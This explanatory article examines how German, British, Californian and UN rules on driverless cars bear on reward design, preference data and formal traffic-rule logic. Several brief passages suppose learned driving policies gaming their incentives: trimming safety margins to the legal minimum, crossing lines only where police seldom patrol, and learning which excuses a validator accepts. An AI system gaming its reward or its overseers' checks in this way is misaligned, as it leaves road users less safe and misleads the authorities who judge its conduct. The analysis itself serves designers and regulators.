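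The benchmark scores five-second plans from both systems without executing them, so the results don't reflect accumulating errors or other drivers' reactions.

### Whose judgement the votes record

People watching a video can't feel the braking. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that annotators find it hard to judge comfort and speed in a simulation, and that their videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Annotators needed at least 20,000 miles of driving experience, so they also judged the scenes as drivers. This requirement excluded children and most people who get around on foot or by bicycle. A cyclist may feel that a car passed much too close even when the pass looks reasonable from above.

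Majorities may also prefer driving that breaks the law. In one pair, all 14 annotators chose a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road over one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-priority rule in such cases, which seems sensible for this pair. But the same method would also favour rolling stops if most people voted for them, just as imitation learning copies them from recordings. The dataset can't be used to check whether people would, because it contains no stop signs or traffic lights. Waymo's raters deduct only 2 points for illegality. A rater would deduct the same amount for a full stop at an empty intersection if they considered it both unnecessary braking and inefficient.

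Agreement with people is an even weaker guide to safety, because it counts every pair equally. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred that it hit the vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both rated hitting the pedestrian as better, although they agreed with people more often overall than the rulebook did. The rulebook ranked this pair correctly because its top priority is avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users. About 14 per cent of the pairs involved a collision, so the models' error was not simply due to a lack of collision examples.

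Even a perfect result on this dataset would prove little about rare events, for the same reason as the short school-bus test in Austin. A model that matched all 1,682 labels could still choose wrongly in up to one in 560 similar situations, at 95 per cent confidence. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only 92 scenarios.

A designer can reduce this risk by fixing the rules on collisions by hand and fitting only the lower priorities to votes, as Chang and colleagues did when they tuned their rankings. The votes would then determine, for example, how far a car may cross a line to give a parked van more room and how closely it may pass a cyclist. The designer would therefore need cyclists among the voters.

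## What the law asks of a vehicle that cannot keep every rule

Crossing a solid line could be illegal even if every annotator preferred it. When a delivery truck blocks the lane and a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, lawmakers have to decide whether it may. Germany requires the car to stop and ask a person. Britain plans to judge it by the standard of a good human driver. California lets police officers report the company afterwards. Training a car to comply would require a different training signal in each place.

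### Germany: stop, propose a path and wait for approval

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. The change took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). Section 1e requires these cars to obey traffic rules without human help. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition. The Act defines this as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, to maximize the safety of passengers, other road users and bystanders.

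The car must then propose ways to continue and send data about the situation to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the car but doesn't have to watch it constantly. Once there is enough data to judge the proposal, the supervisor must approve it if it doesn't endanger road safety. Only the car's own functions do the steering, not the supervisor, according to *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the German federal government's guide to the law.

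The car would stop behind the truck, switch on its hazard lights and propose a path across the solid line. The Act doesn't explicitly allow an approved manoeuvre to break a traffic rule. But the procedure begins only when there is no lawful way to continue, so it would have little purpose if approved manoeuvres had to follow every rule.

For training, this amounts to a hard constraint with one way out. If L(s) is the set of lawful actions in situation s, the policy may choose only from

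L(s) ∪ {stop and propose}

and a path across the line becomes available only after the supervisor approves it.

The designer still has to set the penalty for a request in the reward. Suppose the car loses 0.1 points for each second of delay, an answer takes 40 seconds, and the penalty for using the supervisor's time is 5 points. Asking then loses the car 9 points in total, so it asks only if it expects to wait more than 90 seconds. With a penalty of 100 points, it would wait for more than 17 minutes before asking. If asking lost it no points, it would ask behind every truck that was about to leave. The Act sets no waiting time after which a car counts as unable to continue lawfully, so in practice the penalty would determine it.

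A supervisor can also make mistakes. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. This safeguard might not have prevented the illegal pass in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The check concerns danger to people, and a car that saw no children near the bus might have judged the pass safe.

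Operators must record how often and when supervisors approve manoeuvres. Combined with the sensor data, these records could become training examples of when people consider an exception safe. The examples would include refusals only if the operator recorded those too. But a policy trained on them could only make better proposals. Even if supervisors had approved 98 of its last 100 requests to cross a line, a supervisor would still have to approve the next one.

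Few cars have used the procedure so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars in significant numbers by late May 2026, although some planned to launch robotaxis that year. European type approval was also limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

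### Unavoidable harm and personal characteristics

Section 1e also covers crashes in which the car cannot avoid all harm. The car's accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce damage. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of each and rank human life highest. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weight people differently based on personal characteristics.

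The priority for life means that no amount of damage to parked cars can justify endangering a pedestrian in such a crash. A lexicographic order would guarantee this, but a weighted sum with a fixed penalty for each type of harm would not. The ban on using personal characteristics means that the penalty must be the same for anyone in the same physical danger. For example, a designer could not set a larger penalty for endangering a 20-year-old than for endangering an 80-year-old.

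The section leaves open whether endangering two people is worse than endangering one. It also doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether riding a bicycle counts as one. This matters for Li and Okhrin's suggestion to give vulnerable road users more weight. A designer may be able to avoid the question by estimating injuries better. A cyclist is more likely to die than a belted driver at the same impact speed, so estimating the risk of death accurately already gives the cyclist more protection.

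The ban applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, so a car may still slow down near a school because children may run out. The car is using age to predict what people will do, not to decide how much their lives count.

A policy trained on recordings or votes may have no explicit weight for an inspector to check. The inspector could instead simulate an unavoidable crash twice, changing only a pedestrian's apparent age or sex, and compare the manoeuvres. A difference could mean that the policy values people unequally, or that the car detects children later than adults. Both would be serious faults, but they would need different repairs.

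### Britain: the careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Under section 1, a vehicle travels legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore tolerates some infractions but sets no numerical limit. If the government accepted one infraction per 10,000 miles, a fleet that drove two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, could commit 200 a week. An infraction rate also doesn't distinguish mistakes from violations that are designed in, such as Tesla's at stop signs.

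Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to prepare principles for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall.

The UK government published a draft for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). At that point it had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation. Its earlier *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation the system needs.

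The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. The government argues that such a driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. It also found no agreed definition of a higher standard, and it expects a stricter one to delay the cars and their safety benefits. Some respondents to its call for evidence considered the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired.

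The draft's ten principles describe how a car should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official rules and advice for road users. It should also anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and follow instructions from emergency services. The draft doesn't rank these principles for cases where they conflict.

In Britain, a blocked lane might not create a conflict between rules, because the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. The car can then pass without asking for permission. But it has to judge whether passing is necessary when the driver of a stopped truck is already closing its doors, and whether the road is clear when a bend hides part of it.

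A designer could train for such a standard by having experts score the car's driving and fitting a reward to their scores, as others have done with annotators' votes. British officials have already adapted the assessment framework used by driving examiners to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Examiners know the traffic rules better than most annotators do, but they would still disagree about how a car should handle some bends and trucks.

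Because the draft sets a minimum, a developer could maximise progress among all policies that meet it. Training would then remove any safety margin above that minimum to save time. To prevent this, the reward has to keep increasing with safety after the car has met the standard.

#### Why the draft has no numerical target

Respondents suggested targets such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government objects that early trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets them. Waymo's figures from June 2026 support this objection. They imply that human drivers on the same kinds of streets would have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.6 million miles, so a car only as safe as those drivers would have about an 80 per cent chance of completing a million-mile trial without one.

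A single target could also conceal harm to one group. In an invented example, human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year. Automated cars reduce the first number to 30 and raise the second to 30. Total injuries fall by 40 per cent, so a reward that counts injuries favours the automated cars, although they injure half as many cyclists again. The draft asks cars to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. In training, this suggests a separate limit for each group g:

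D_g(π) ≤ η_g

where D_g is the expected harm to that group under policy π and η_g is the most that the designer allows. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so somebody still has to choose the limits.

Another principle is that evidence drawn from human driving should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. The principle is meant for judging whether a car is safe, but a developer who applied it to training data would have to remove rolling stops and illegal passes.

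#### The United Nations regulation

The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems sets nearly the same standard, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system, justify their test methods and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026, the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

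Its general standard doesn't settle whether a car may cross the line beside the truck. The standard could still affect the reward indirectly, because a manufacturer that must defend its safety argument to an approval authority may have to explain why its car takes a given risk.

### California: a notice to the company

Police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted in the Miami Herald, called this a "gap in how moving violations are handled". Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which the DMV's rules define as the company that holds the permit. Assembly Bill 1777 created this process. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, hoped the process would give the DMV enough data to track vehicle safety, according to the California State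 Assembly (2024).

Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an alleged violation leaves a notice of noncompliance in the car, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the incident as a danger to others. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit or face restrictions. The memo mentions no fine for the violation itself and doesn't require anyone to publish the notices.

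Land Line reports criticism that the bill doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. The DMV has since partly answered this. According to The Washington Times (2026), it will investigate and decide what the company must fix, and it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that restrictions can cover fleet size, location, speed and weather.

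In California, a self-driving car behind the truck doesn't need a supervisor's permission to cross the line. The company decides in advance whether its cars do this, and an officer who sees one cross may issue a notice.

A penalty for each crossing is a poor model of this system, because the costly sanction depends on how the whole fleet behaves. Suppose 1,000 cars each cross a solid line once a day, and an officer issues a notice for one crossing in 500. The company receives about 60 notices a month. If the DMV restricted the permit at 50, any single crossing would seem almost free, but the policy as a whole would cost the company its permission to operate in some places. A reward for the fleet would look more like

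J(π) − P × Pr(N(π) > n)

where N is the number of notices that the policy produces in a month, n is the number the DMV tolerates, and P is the cost of the restriction. This is also a reward with a loophole. The company can get below the limit by crossing fewer lines, or by crossing them only where officers seldom patrol.

Sanctions also arrive too rarely and too late for a learning algorithm to use directly. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026, and the DMV barred them from the freeways in November. CBS News reports that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures, and that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy. The software had changed between May and November, so the ban was partly a response to driving policies that no longer existed. A notice is more useful because it can lead engineers to the recording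 of a particular incident, which they can use to build a simulated test or a new penalty.

Notices cover only violations, so a car that waits needlessly behind a truck for an hour may never receive one. A car trained only on notices would become too cautious. The new regulations partly correct this by requiring data on cars that get stuck and on hard braking.

They also create a new conflict between rules. Emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. A car stuck behind the truck might have to cross the solid line to leave. The DMV's announcement doesn't specify which rule takes priority. Under the German Act, the car would refer the choice to its supervisor, if the supervisor could answer in time.

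### When pulling over is the wrong fallback

A fallback to a minimal-risk condition depends on the car recognising which condition has the least risk. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her along the street trapped underneath. In a recall the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

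Getting out of traffic after a side collision is usually sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in the lane. A hypothetical reward function can show when moving is the wrong choice. Suppose it deducts 100 points for a second crash, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the car stays put, and 1,000 points for dragging a person.

| After the impact | Chance that someone is under the car | Expected penalty for staying | Expected penalty for pulling over |
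|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape with a van, nobody nearby | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Probable side collision, but a pedestrian was close by | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pedestrian hit and no longer visible | 30% | 0.1 | 300 |

The car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. In the second row, that chance is 1 per cent, so the car should stay where it is. If the perception software passes on only the most likely explanation, the planner receives "side collision" and pulls over. If the software also passes on the 1 per cent chance that someone is underneath, the planner keeps the car in place with the same weights. It would do so even if the risk of a second crash were ten times as high.

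The German definition would not have prevented this mistake. It refers to the safest possible place and includes the safety of people outside the car, so dragging somebody to the kerb clearly fails it. But a car that has not detected the person underneath would still select the kerb as the safest place.

The German Act requires a supervisor to approve a manoeuvre that breaks traffic law, but the car enters a minimal-risk condition on its own. The supervisor has to contact the passengers only afterwards, which would not help someone trapped under the car. A designer could add a rule that keeps the car still after any contact with a person, or any impact near someone it has lost track of, until a human has checked the surroundings.

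Requiring human approval for every fallback would create another problem, because the Act also requires a car to stop safely in a minimal-risk condition when it loses contact with its supervisor. If a mobile network failed across a city, all the cars that relied on it would have to stop at about the same time, and some would block streets that ambulances needed.

### Turning traffic codes into logic

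A program can enforce a legal constraint only if it can tell whether an action breaks the law. Researchers have therefore translated parts of traffic codes into formal logic. A speed limit is easy to express:

always v(t) ≤ v_max(t)

The smallest value of v_max − v (the speed limit minus the car's speed) during a drive can serve as a score, so a car whose top speed is 33 miles an hour in a 30 zone gets −3.

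Formal logic can express a duty to drive at a reasonable speed as v(t) ≤ v_reasonable(t), which looks exact, but someone still has to define v_reasonable. Rizaldi and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they formalised German overtaking rules in 2017, and argued that lawyers and engineers should clarify terms such as "safe distance". Maierhofer and colleagues, who formalised German motorway rules in 2020, proposed using court decisions to make such terms concrete.

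Motional and Kontrol, a developer of software that checks whether vehicles follow traffic rules, tested how far two translations of the same law can differ. Each company separately translated Nevada's rules about yielding at intersections and using turn signals, using similar mathematics but different assumptions. Motional tried to capture the purpose of each rule as well as its wording, which made its versions broader and more restrictive. Kontrol kept as close to the text as it could and assumed that other provisions covered whatever the text left out.

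In a yielding rule, the place where two cars conflict could mean the whole intersection or only the area where their paths overlap. Suppose a 5-metre car crosses a 20-metre intersection at 10 metres a second, and its path overlaps with another car's only in the first 8 metres. It clears the overlap after 1.3 seconds and the intersection after 2.5. If the second car enters after 2 seconds, it has yielded under the narrower definition but not the broader one. A reward based on the broader definition would penalise it for a manoeuvre that many drivers would consider normal.

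Some rules make no sense for a machine. According to Singapore's technical guidance for automated vehicles, the duty to check the rear-view mirror before changing lanes doesn't apply to them. Translating the rule literally into a reward would penalise a car for not using a mirror when its cameras cover the view behind.

#### Letting a judge decide on exceptions

Sartor and Wyner's *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* starts from the problem that nobody can list every acceptable exception to a traffic rule, such as mounting the pavement or moving past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. The paper represents part of the Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into a logic program. Given that a car is at a junction and the light is red, the program should return that the car cannot enter.

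The framework has three kinds of agent. The vehicle checks its intended action against the rules and may have a reason to break one. A detector, such as a speed camera, records only the violation. A validator, acting as a police officer or judge, receives the detector's report and the vehicle's account, including its reasoning. It then imposes a penalty or accepts the circumstances as mitigating. The rules include a general term for abnormal situations to allow for exceptions that nobody has listed. The vehicle can also invoke this term for reasons that arise during the drive.

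The general term makes the rules more flexible, but the validator still needs a standard for accepting a reason. Sartor and Wyner also assume that the sensor reports are correct, so a car that misclassified a queue at a red light as parked vehicles could submit a logical justification for driving past it. If engineers trained a policy to avoid the validator's penalties, the policy might learn which justifications the validator accepts as well as which manoeuvres are right.

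In the proposed penalty system, each vehicle starts with a number of points, loses some for every confirmed violation, and becomes less likely to break rules as its points run out. This imitates licences for human drivers, but in a fleet that runs a single policy, the points would have to belong to the policy rather than to each car. Otherwise, if 1,000 cars are each allowed three violations, the policy can repeat the same mistake 3,000 times before every car runs out of points.

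Germany's procedure also depends on this kind of translation, although a person makes the final decision. The car must detect that it can continue only by breaking the law before it can refer the choice to a supervisor. If its software omits the ban on crossing a solid line, the car will cross without referring the choice. It will refer the choice unnecessarily if the software includes the ban but omits an exception for blocked lanes, such as the one on which Bogdoll and colleagues based their reward.
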